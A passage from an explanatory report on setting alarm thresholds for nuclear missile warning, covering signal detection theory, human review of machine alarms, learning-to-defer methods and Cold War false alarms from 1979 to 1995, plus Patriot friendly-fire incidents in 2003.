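Extra minutes are valuable because crews can soon recognize most false indications as false. Barrett and colleagues assume that crews take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one, with a plausible range of one to six, and that the times follow an exponential distribution, in which long times are rarer than short ones. With an average of 3.5 minutes, 56% of false indications would still be unresolved after two minutes, 6% after ten, and 0.3% after twenty. These percentages depend on the assumed distribution, and a subtle computer fault might take much longer to find.

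### Pearl Harbor as a warning problem

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models the choice between alerting and waiting, and applies the model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Every 12 hours, a hypothetical US Navy analyst can issue an alert for one of six possible targets or wait for more intelligence. The model assigns each target a loss if Japan strikes it without warning, a loss for issuing the alert, and a minimum lead time for a useful response.

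The analyst last hears from the Japanese aircraft carriers on November 26, when they are in their home waters. Real naval analysts took the radio silence that followed as a sign that the carriers were still at home. In the model, silence has a probability of 80% if the carriers are at home or in the open ocean, but only 20% if they are near Japan's island bases in the central Pacific, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. Each silent period therefore makes a voyage across the open ocean towards Oahu a little more likely.

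The prior probability that the carriers' target was Manila Bay in the Philippines was 85.5%, against 9.5% for Oahu. But Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that the loss from an unannounced strike would be ten times as large at Oahu as at Manila Bay. The loss from an alert for Oahu was only a hundred-thousandth of the loss from a missed attack there, and the fleet needed two days' notice. The model also discounted future losses by 1.5% a day, because American commanders wanted to delay war while they built up their forces. This discounting gives the analyst a reason not to alert too early.

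The model issued an alert for Oahu on December 2, five days before the attack, when the estimated probability of an attack there within a week was too small to show on their graph. Three days later, the estimate for the next four days was still only about half a percent. The alert therefore did not depend on the analyst predicting the attack. Manila Bay remained the more likely target throughout.

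The result is less convincing as evidence that the method would have worked in 1941. With those costs, even ignoring the discounting, an alert is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds one in 100,000, so the result depended mostly on the assumed costs. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that there is very little evidence that American leaders held such values. They found the result more sensitive to the cost of a missed attack than to the cost of an alert or the lead time. They also needed about 14,000 probability assessments and generated most of them with simple formulas.

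The model is also a poor fit for missile warning because it assumes that an attack will happen sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. That may be a fair approximation for the Pacific in late 1941. In peacetime missile warning, nearly every alarm is false, and the model leaves out most of the harm a false alarm can do.

### Launch policies as thresholds

A country's policy on when to launch its missiles is also a threshold. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies for American nuclear forces: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. They considered the reliability of the sensors, communication links and computers; the steps needed to authorize a launch; and a rough estimate of which forces would survive an attack. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods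 for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), engineers developed this kind of analysis in the 1970s to study nuclear reactor accidents.

For each policy, Paté-Cornell and Neu calculated the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability of being unable to respond to a real attack. They then examined how moving away from launch on impact trades one risk against the other. This is like plotting four points on an ROC curve for the whole command system rather than for a single sensor. The second probability covers more than missed detections, because a country can detect an attack and still lose the forces it needs to respond.

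Authors define launch on warning and launch under attack differently. For Barrett and colleagues, launch on warning requires evidence from one family of sensors, and launch under attack requires it from both satellites and radar. Marsh concluded that accidental nuclear war was not very probable under the stricter policy but significantly more likely under launch on warning. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott's *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) estimated from NORAD's data that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack about half the time.

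Barrett and colleagues extended this work to estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. They used NORAD's conference counts for 1977 to 1983 as the rate of false indications and assumed that Russia's rate was similar. They put the most likely probability of a crisis at 2% a year, based on one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They also assumed that two sensors would have to confirm an attack in calm periods, but that weaker evidence would be enough in a crisis. They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its plausible range.

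The average result was a 2% chance a year and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of the results ran from 0.02% to 7%. Crises accounted for about half of the average risk, although in the model they last only about half a day a year on average. If leaders never believe a warning in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

Barrett and colleagues also tested how much the risk would fall if there were more time to assess a warning. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one did so, it fell to 0.5%. The number of false indications was the same in all three cases, and the whole improvement came from having longer to recognize them as false.

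These percentages depend heavily on how leaders would react, and there is hardly any evidence about that. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability of launch from zero to 100% as equally plausible, which amounts to assuming that leaders would launch half the time. For calm periods, they had one relevant case, a 1995 Norwegian research rocket that led Russian leaders to consider a response, and the resulting formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. No nuclear war happened in the 37 years they considered, but that rules out only a yearly risk above about 8%. Their comparison between more and less decision time is more trustworthy than their totals. The model also leaves out missed attacks, so it can help to estimate the harm from a false alarm but cannot set a threshold on its own.

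Podvig warns that operators and leaders may trust a very reliable system so much that they don't question a false warning when one comes. The risk of a mistaken launch is the frequency of false alarms times the chance that people act on one, so it could rise even as the alarms become rarer. He thinks the American system might therefore be more dangerous in this respect than the less reliable Russian one. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but it is a reason to recalculate the expected harm from a false alarm whenever people trust a new detector more than the old one.

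### When the inputs are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior or the costs. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett write in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the probability of nuclear war has received little scholarly attention. Carl Lundgren estimated that it was above 50% over 66 years, or at least 1% a year if the risk was steady. That is close to the rate of one attack a century used above, but his figure includes wars that begin by accident, which are not attacks that a warning system should have detected. Standley and colleagues' 8.8% figure is for any war in which another state attacks NATO.

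The threshold depends on the logarithm of these guesses, so it is less sensitive to them than it may seem. With a d′ of 6, raising the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 8.8% a year lowers the threshold by only 0.36. The next table shows the effect of mistakes in setting the threshold when the true rate is one attack a century and a false alarm is a thousandth as bad as a miss.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Threshold | False alarms a year | Attacks missed | Total expected cost, compared with the best |
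|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs | 4.81 | 0.39 | 12% | 1 |
| Thinks attacks are ten times rarer than they are | 5.20 | 0.05 | 21% | 1.4 |
| Thinks attacks are ten times more common than they are | 4.43 | 2.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| Correct inputs, but a weaker detector (d′ = 5) | 4.67 | 0.78 | 37% | 2.9 |
| Never raises an alarm | None | 0 | 100% | 6.4 |

A tenfold mistake about the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss would have the same effect as a tenfold mistake about the prior. Either mistake at most doubles the total harm here, a smaller increase than a drop in d′ from 6 to 5 would cause. But larger disagreements are common. If one official thinks a false alarm would lead to some lost sleep and another thinks it could start a war, their estimates of the harm may differ by a factor of a million or more. The rule can't settle their disagreement, but it does show that they are probably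 imagining different responses to the alarm.

The far tail of the curve for harmless events is a more serious weakness than the guesses about costs. The curve implies that fewer than one harmless minute in 800 million should raise an alarm at a threshold of 5.96, so it would take more than 1,500 years of data to see one. Computer faults and test data may produce attack-like scores that no bell curve predicts. If they do so in one minute out of 10 million, or about once in 19 years, no score from that system can have a likelihood ratio above 10 million. The rule with equal costs requires 52.6 million, so the system should never raise that kind of alarm by itself, however high the score. Retraining the detector would not help if the fault lies elsewhere, and the extra evidence would have to come from a source that does not share the fault.

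Officials can instead set the threshold without priors or costs by capping the false-alarm rate and catching as many attacks as the cap allows. If they accept one false alarm a decade and d′ is 6, the threshold is about 5.08 and the system misses 18% of attacks. Officials can compare a cap with peacetime records, and they don't have to agree on how likely a nuclear attack is.

But a cap on false alarms still implies a judgment about costs. If attacks come once a century, a cap of one false alarm a decade is the best choice only for someone who thinks a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If attacks come once in a thousand years, the ratio is about 2,000. In the 13-day crisis described above, keeping the same cap would mean treating a false alarm as about 1.4 times as bad as a miss, which may be right for launching missiles but is absurd for waking a commander. Officials who use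 a cap should work out the implied cost ratio and ask whether they believe it, and they would still need a different cap for each response. Compliance is also slow to check, because it takes about 30 years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one a decade.

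## What theory says a human reviewer adds

The calculations so far have treated the machine's alarm as the final decision, but in practice a crew checks it first. Detection theory treats the crew as a second detector with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. How much the crew adds depends on how the two judgments are combined and on whether the crew has evidence that the machine lacks.

### Two detectors

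The choice here is the same as with the satellite and the radar. Sending a warning forward only if both the reviewer and the machine detect an attack reduces false alarms but increases misses, and sending it forward if either does has the opposite effect. A crew that reviews only the machine's alarms is applying the rule that both must agree.

The machine in the illustrative calculation detects 99% of attacks and raises 66 false alarms a year. If a reviewer with independent evidence, such as data from a sensor the machine does not use, rejects 99% of false alarms and 5% of true ones, about 0.7 false alarms a year remain and the pair detects 94% of attacks. A reviewer who sees only the machine's verdict cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If this reviewer rejects 20% of all alarms out of general skepticism, about 53 false alarms a year remain and detection falls to 79%.

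The table compares these reviewers with a simpler remedy, which is to raise the machine's threshold and have no reviewer at all.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, threshold 3.66 | 66 | 99% |
| Reviewer sees only the verdict and rejects 20% of alarms | 53 | 79% |
| Machine alone, threshold 3.72 | 53 | 98.9% |
| Reviewer with independent evidence checks every alarm | 0.7 | 94% |
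| Machine alone, threshold 4.71 | 0.7 | 90% |
| Same reviewer also checks every silence, and either can raise the alarm | 5,300 | 99.95% |
| Same reviewer weighs the machine's score together with their own evidence | 0.7 | 99.4% |

A reviewer who sees only the machine's verdict does worse than a slightly higher threshold with no reviewer, which removes the same 13 false alarms a year and loses almost no detections. Even the well-informed reviewer is only four percentage points ahead of a stricter threshold, which needs no staff or time. The value of review comes from the reviewer's independent information, and a simple veto wastes part of it. The last row is an upper limit because it assumes that the reviewer's evidence also follows two bell curves and that the reviewer weighs it perfectly. But it suggests that crews should see the machine's score as well as its verdict.

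*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the most a person can gain from an aid that signals only "alarm" or "no alarm". If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1 and independent evidence, the pair can reach a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 1.4 if the aid passed on the full strength of its evidence. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good.

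Those best cases assume that the person gives the aid exactly the right weight. Someone who overrules a much better machine too often makes the pair perform worse than the machine alone, and someone who trusts a poor machine too much does worse than they would without it. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people tended to make both mistakes. As machine learning gets better at reading satellite data, a crew that looks at the same data has less to add and can do more harm. The crew's value would come increasingly from other evidence, such as a radar track, a call to the sensor site or knowledge of a planned test launch.

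### Why the pair needs a different threshold

The two-detector analysis goes back to Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*. They studied an arrangement common on flight decks and in power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor alerts an operator, who examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modeled the operator and the monitor as detectors observing noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and operator together.

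The illustrative machine shows why. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, its best threshold alone is 5.96, where it misses 48.5% of attacks and raises one false alarm in about 1,500 years. Now add the reviewer who passes 1% of false alarms and 95% of true ones. Most of the machine's false alarms no longer do any harm, because the reviewer stops them. The likelihood ratio that the machine should require therefore changes:

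**β for the machine in a pair = β for the machine alone × (share of false alarms the reviewer passes / share of true alarms the reviewer passes)**

Here β falls from 52.6 million to about 554,000, and the threshold from 5.96 to 5.20. The machine and reviewer together then miss 25% of attacks and raise one false alarm in about 2,000 years, both better than the machine alone. If the operator adds the reviewer but leaves the threshold at 5.96, false alarms, which were already rare enough, become extremely rare, but the pair misses 51% of attacks, slightly more than the machine alone.

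Workload, however, is a reason to set the threshold higher. A lower threshold sends people more alarms, and they may check each one less carefully. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest smoke. It would miss very few fires, but the household might learn to ignore it and be less safe than with a less sensitive one. The calculation above assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate at any workload. That assumption is harmless at a threshold of 5.20, where the machine raises a false alarm about once in 20 years, but not for a system that sends its crew dozens of alarms a day.

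The balance between the two effects depends on the people and the task. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker. On the easier passages, the more able participants made 30% fewer errors when the software flagged words more readily, but this did not hold for all participants and passages. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that helped them more. Correcting spelling is very different from missile warning, but the result is a reason to test thresholds on the crews who will use them instead of asking which one they prefer.

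Sorkin and Woods also warned that a machine and its reviewer may together be able to reach only a narrow range of detection and error rates. For example, if the reviewer rejects 5% of true alarms, the pair cannot detect more than 95% of attacks, however low the machine's threshold is. Officials who need 99% would have to give the reviewer better evidence or let some alarms through without review.

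### Shared errors

The well-informed reviewer's results depend on their errors being independent of the machine's. Suppose that a tenth of the 66 false alarms come from a fault that also corrupts the reviewer's data, so that the reviewer accepts all of them. Then about 7 false alarms get through each year, 6.6 from the fault and 0.6 from other causes. That is about ten times as many as with independent errors, although the reviewer is as skilled as before.

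Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, used signal detection theory to show that once the errors of a person and a machine are correlated above a critical level, no rule that combines their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Their formula for that level is an approximation for detectors not much better than chance, so it gives no usable number for missile warning. The limit also does not cover people who reach new answers by talking to each other. A crew that telephones a radar site can still help, because the call provides evidence that neither the crew nor the machine had.

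How developers build a detector affects this correlation. If they train it on events that warning crews labeled, it will probably learn some of the crews' mistakes, and the same crews will then be poor at catching them. A reviewer who works from the machine's processed display has a similar problem, because the display lacks anything the processing removed and includes anything false that it added.

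The same reasoning applies to paired sensors. Marsh calculated how often false alarms on two sensors would overlap for the three minutes needed to carry out a launch order. She assumed one false alarm a year, arriving at random. For a land-based missile, a second false alarm would have to follow within 27 minutes of the first. The probability of that is about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of about 19,500 years. For a submarine-launched missile, the second alarm would have to follow within nine minutes, and the average wait would be about 58,400 years. She regarded these as minimum waits because her rate combined both kinds of sensor, so some overlaps would involve two sensors of the same kind.

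These waiting times are minimums only if the sensors fail independently. If just 1% of the false alarms came from a fault that made both sensors appear to report an attack, double false alarms would occur about once a century, nearly 200 times as often as in Marsh's land-based case. Marsh acknowledged that sabotage would also shorten the wait. To find out how much protection a second sensor or a reviewer adds, engineers would need to measure how often it is wrong at the same time as the first sensor, which is harder than measuring how often each is wrong.

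### Minutes, staff and queues

Waiting for a second sensor leaves less time for human review. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, list how long American leaders would have to decide. For an attack by land-based missiles, the most likely figure is about 20 minutes if one kind of sensor is enough and about 15 if both must confirm. With the 3.5-minute average used earlier, losing those five minutes raises the share of false indications still unresolved at the deadline from 0.3% to 1.3%. Waiting is usually worthwhile, since the second sensor will dismiss many false indications on its own. In a submarine attack, however, waiting for both can use up all the time. Relying on one kind of sensor leaves about three minutes, after which 40% of false indications would still be unresolved.

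Researchers disagree about what happens when an alarm goes unresolved. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, who later worked with Michael Wallace on the estimate of false alarms in a long crisis, built a model in which accidental war begins whenever an alarm takes longer to resolve than the time left to launch. Marsh objected that retaliation is automatic in this model, when a president could decide not to launch. Her objection is sound, but it means that the last safeguard is a president's doubt rather than anything the reviewers have established.

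Staff shortages are unlikely to matter on an ordinary day. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences on possible threats a year, a single team that spent 3.5 minutes on each would be busy less than 0.2% of the time. But alarms can arrive together. If ten came in the same minute and the team reviewed them one at a time, it would finish the last one after 35 minutes, by which time a real missile would have landed.

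Delays also grow much faster than the number of alarms. Suppose alarms arrive at random and one team reviews them in order, with the same 3.5-minute average. At 200 alarms a day, the average time from an alarm to the end of its review is about 7 minutes. At 300 a day it is 13 minutes, and at 350 it is 23. Going from 300 to 350 adds only a sixth more alarms but nearly doubles the delay, because the team has little spare time to catch up. A wartime load of hundreds of launches a day could therefore overwhelm a team that seemed large enough in peacetime.

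Average workload is a poor basis for deciding how many reviewers to have. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person handles in each period, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be impossible on a particular day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds that a person's accuracy changes with how many cases they have already handled, and its method keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit.

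### Passing only uncertain cases to people

Both papers belong to a field called learning to defer, which studies when a model should decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. The simplest scheme uses two thresholds. The model raises the alarm by itself when the score is above the upper threshold, dismisses the event when it is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a reviewer.

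In the running example, suppose the thresholds are 3.66 and 5.96 and the reviewer is the well-informed one. About half of all attacks score above 5.96 and skip the review, so the reviewer cannot reject them by mistake. Detection rises from 94% to 97%, and false alarms stay at about 0.7 a year. Skipping the review also saves time on the strongest signals.

Fixed thresholds work badly when the workload varies. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied social media platforms where a model decides which posts to remove and which to send to human moderators. With fixed thresholds, a surge of borderline posts creates a long queue, while in a quiet period moderators sit idle and the model makes mistakes they could have corrected. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected harm from trusting the model exceeds the delay one more case would impose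 on the rest of the queue. If the model alone or people alone make every decision, the extra loss compared with an ideal policy for the same staff can grow in proportion to how long a post stays relevant, but with their rule it grows only with the square root of that time.

The rule of relying more on the machine as the queue grows is harder to defend for missile warning, because an attack itself causes a surge. People would have the smallest role when the decision mattered most, and an enemy could reduce that role by filling the queue with decoys. Reviewing a salvo as one event would ease the problem, because a crew does not have to confirm 200 tracks separately to establish that an attack is under way.

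A more basic weakness is that deferral catches only the errors the model is unsure about. In the previous section's example, a computer fault produces attack-like scores about once in 19 years. Scores above 5.96 skip the reviewer, so the system would raise a false alarm about that often. If the reviewer checked these alarms too, and the fault did not affect their evidence, one would get through about once in 1,900 years. Accepting more frequent false alarms for three percentage points of extra detection would be a serious risk if an alarm could lead to a nuclear launch, though perhaps not if it only told troops to take shelter.

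Machine learning models make confident mistakes of this kind, particularly under distribution shift, when the data differ from those used to build them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other corruption. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models were so confident that a rule for deferring uncertain cases would have sent almost none to a person. Neither rescaling the models' confidence nor combining several models solved the problem. A more elaborate method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. The models were classifying scenes, such as types of land use, and thick cloud may have hidden the features they needed, but a picture that nobody could classify should still go to a person.

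*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tests that included corrupted photographs and cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system. It recommends combining deferral with safeguards such as a separate check for distribution shift. A warning center that did this would send an event to a person if the score was uncertain, or if the data looked unfamiliar, whatever the score. A center could also require human review of every alarm that might lead to an irreversible step, and use deferral only for the others.

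### Reviewing alarms and reviewing silences

Most proposals for human review have a person check the machine's alarms. This can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch an attack that the machine missed, and every true alarm that the reviewer rejects becomes another miss. A reviewer can reduce misses only by checking cases where the machine raised no alarm.

The illustrative machine makes about 526,000 judgments a year and is silent in all but 66 of them. If the well-informed reviewer checked every silence with the same 1% false-alarm rate, they would add about 5,300 false alarms a year and catch one extra attack in roughly 11,000 years. At 3.5 minutes a check, checking would also keep three or four teams busy around the clock.

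Part of the trouble is that the reviewer in this example applies the same standard to silences as to alarms. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a reviewer should need less evidence to declare an attack after an alarm than after a silence, because the machine's output has already changed the odds. Here an alarm raises the probability of an attack to about one in 6,700, and a silence lowers it to about one in 5 billion. If the consequences of errors are the same in both cases, the reviewer should need evidence about 800,000 times as strong to overturn a silence as to confirm an alarm.

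A more practical approach is to have a person review only the cases that score just below the alarm threshold. In the example, the machine would call a reviewer at a score of 3 and raise an alarm at 3.66. Scores between the two occur less than twice a day and include about 86% of the attacks that the machine alone would miss. But this works only for attacks that leave a fairly strong signal. An attack that the sensors do not detect, or a new type of missile that the model confidently classifies as harmless, would score far below 3. Catching it would require another source of evidence, such as a different sensor or an intelligence report, that can prompt a review regardless of the machine's score.

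Gadala and colleagues also note that users sometimes take the absence of a prompt as a sign that there is nothing to find. In a study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the software could withhold 28 of its 135 predictions. The model's accuracy on those 28 averaged just 10%. Withholding them reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led clinicians to miss more diagnoses. A warning display should therefore distinguish "no attack detected" from "unable to judge".

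Failing to review cases where the system raised no alert also distorts what the model learns. On the platforms that Lykouris and Weng describe, people label only the posts that the model sends them, so the model gets no correction on the rest. They propose also sending some posts for review mainly to improve the model, with at most one of these in the queue at a time. A warning center could use the same method to review a sample of the cases where its system raised no alert. In peacetime the sample would contain no attacks, but it might include foreign test launches that the system had missed.

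## What past false alarms and missed warnings show

Reviewers are most useful when they have evidence the machine lacks. Officers had such evidence in the best-documented American false alarms of the Cold War, and they needed it because the sensors had detected nothing.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that NORAD could have prevented the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which came from test data and a faulty component respectively. But the auditors expected sensors to keep misreading some events because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

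An alert threshold affects only the false alarms caused by misreadings, in which a harmless event such as sunlight on clouds resembles an attack. A stricter threshold would reject some of these readings but would also miss some attacks. Changing the threshold would not prevent false alarms caused by test data or a broken part, which can make an attack appear on the screen at full strength, or by an operator's mistake like the one behind Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

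### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, and the simulation had got into the live warning display.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data straight from the sensors, and within 60 seconds their officers saw that these data did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected nothing either. NORAD's own staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but they began to notice inconsistencies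 after about a minute. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alert.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that by then ten fighters had taken off in response, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

A higher threshold would not have helped, because engineers design simulated attacks to look real. A machine learning detector that read the same processed data would probably have classified the simulation as a real attack. The officers avoided the error because they could also get sensor data without going through the faulty computer.

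NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before the alarm, but officials refused for lack of funds, and it got a separate test facility only afterward. In a March 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact failure. The engineers had therefore blocked the route the test data had taken without establishing whether a person or a machine had let the data through.

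Accounts of the day also conflict. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that the alarm was false. But accounts usually place the November alarm during morning working hours, and the alarm of June 3, 1980 began at 2:26 a.m., so Gates may have merged the two. According to another National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the missiles appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes.

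### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timings. On May 28, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On June 3 it showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes the command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The count was 2,020 six minutes after the first false display that day. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

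According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different data.

Closing the incident took much longer. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The Pentagon's duty officer had called it partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

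When the fault came back on June 6, a software change meant to recognize it did not do so at once. Strategic Air Command again started its bombers' engines, but people responded faster this time. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data, and the bomber alert ended after 17 minutes.

The faulty chip was in equipment that sent out NORAD's results after the computers had analyzed the sensor data. NORAD's own warning screen never showed the false missiles, so no change to the detector or its threshold could have prevented the alarm. NORAD changed the format of the line-check messages and installed a display that let its crews see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts.

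Brown wrote that Strategic Air Command started engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. The two false alarms wasted some fuel and sleep. That seems acceptable for protecting the bombers, provided that the Soviet Union did not mistake the precautions for preparations to attack. When journalists asked whether such a chain reaction could happen, an American defense official would not rule it out.

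### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge of checking its warnings.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite, the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were almost exactly in line. The satellite viewed the field at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight weak, but near the autumn equinox high clouds could reflect many times more light than usual into its infrared sensors. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it fits the geometry, and the Soviet Union's later changes to the system support it.

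Petrov judged the alarm to be false because he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles and he distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The ground radars showed nothing unusual, but they could give at most about 15 minutes' warning. For roughly the first half of a missile's flight, the lack of a radar detection was no evidence against an attack, so Petrov had to rely on the small number of missiles reported and his distrust of the satellites.

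The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. The computers sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centers would have assessed this one. Soviet forces were organized to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and an alarm from satellites alone would at most have led to a preliminary order that readied them. He still made the right call under great pressure, without knowing what his superiors would do.

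This was a threshold error. Requiring a brighter signal might have rejected the reflections, but they looked so much like missile plumes that it could also have rejected some real launches. Soviet engineers apparently chose to collect better evidence instead. From the following year, a satellite in a different orbit watched the same missile fields from a second angle, so at least one view was always free of reflections. In detection theory terms, they raised d′ and did not have to choose between more misses and more false alarms.

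The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, so its engineers had few records of how sunlight affected the satellites' readings near an equinox. A machine learning detector trained on those records would have had the same gap. By 2000, Russia had more than 15 years of data on misleading natural events.

### A research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never got to the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. By the usual account, officers tracked the rocket for about eight minutes before they were sure it was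 heading away from Russia. How close Russia came to a decision on retaliation is still disputed.

The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. A threshold strict enough to suppress the alarm would also have screened out real missiles that looked the same. Passing Norway's notice on to the crews would have taken almost no effort and given them a strong reason to expect a harmless launch.

Petrov's reasoning suggests another possible threshold, the number of missiles. The four nuclear false alarms differ greatly in this respect.

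| Alarm | Missiles reported | Main reason for dismissing it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 from submarines alone | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Under 6 minutes |
| June 3, 1980 | Between 2 and 2,020, changing constantly | Sensors had detected nothing, and screens disagreed | Minutes to recognize, 32 to close |
| September 1983 | 5 | Too few for an American first strike | Petrov judged it before radar could confirm |
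| January 1995 | 1 | The rocket was heading away from Russia | About 8 minutes |

A rule that ignored attacks of fewer than ten missiles would have prevented the false alarms of 1983 and 1995. It would not have prevented the 1979 alarm, and would have delayed the June 1980 alarm by only a few seconds. The rule would also miss a small attack meant to prepare the way for a larger one. In 1995, Russian officers feared that a single warhead might explode high above the country and blind its radars. A small number of missiles is therefore a good reason to wait for more evidence before retaliating, but not to ignore the warning.

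### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

The Patriot air defense system identifies threats and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On March 23, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily compare their track with anyone else's.

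A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. In this case, a stricter threshold could have saved the aircraft at little risk. The crew's training had also focused on recognizing threats in general rather than false alarms.

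A different failure led to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2. According to later studies, a false ballistic missile track appeared on a battery's screen, possibly because of interference between radars. The crew had been keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, which was supposed to leave the final decision to fire with people, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired.

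Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot. It also counted three incidents involving friendly aircraft, including one in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had targeted it. That is about one incident per 14,000 sorties, although the rate for aircraft that came within range must have been higher. But three of Patriot's 12 targets were friendly, a false-alarm ratio of 25%. The panel found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving operators more control.

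### The surprise attack of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of October 6, 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched their armies gather for days but rated the probability of war as low until the day before. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack without aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack alone. They interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise.

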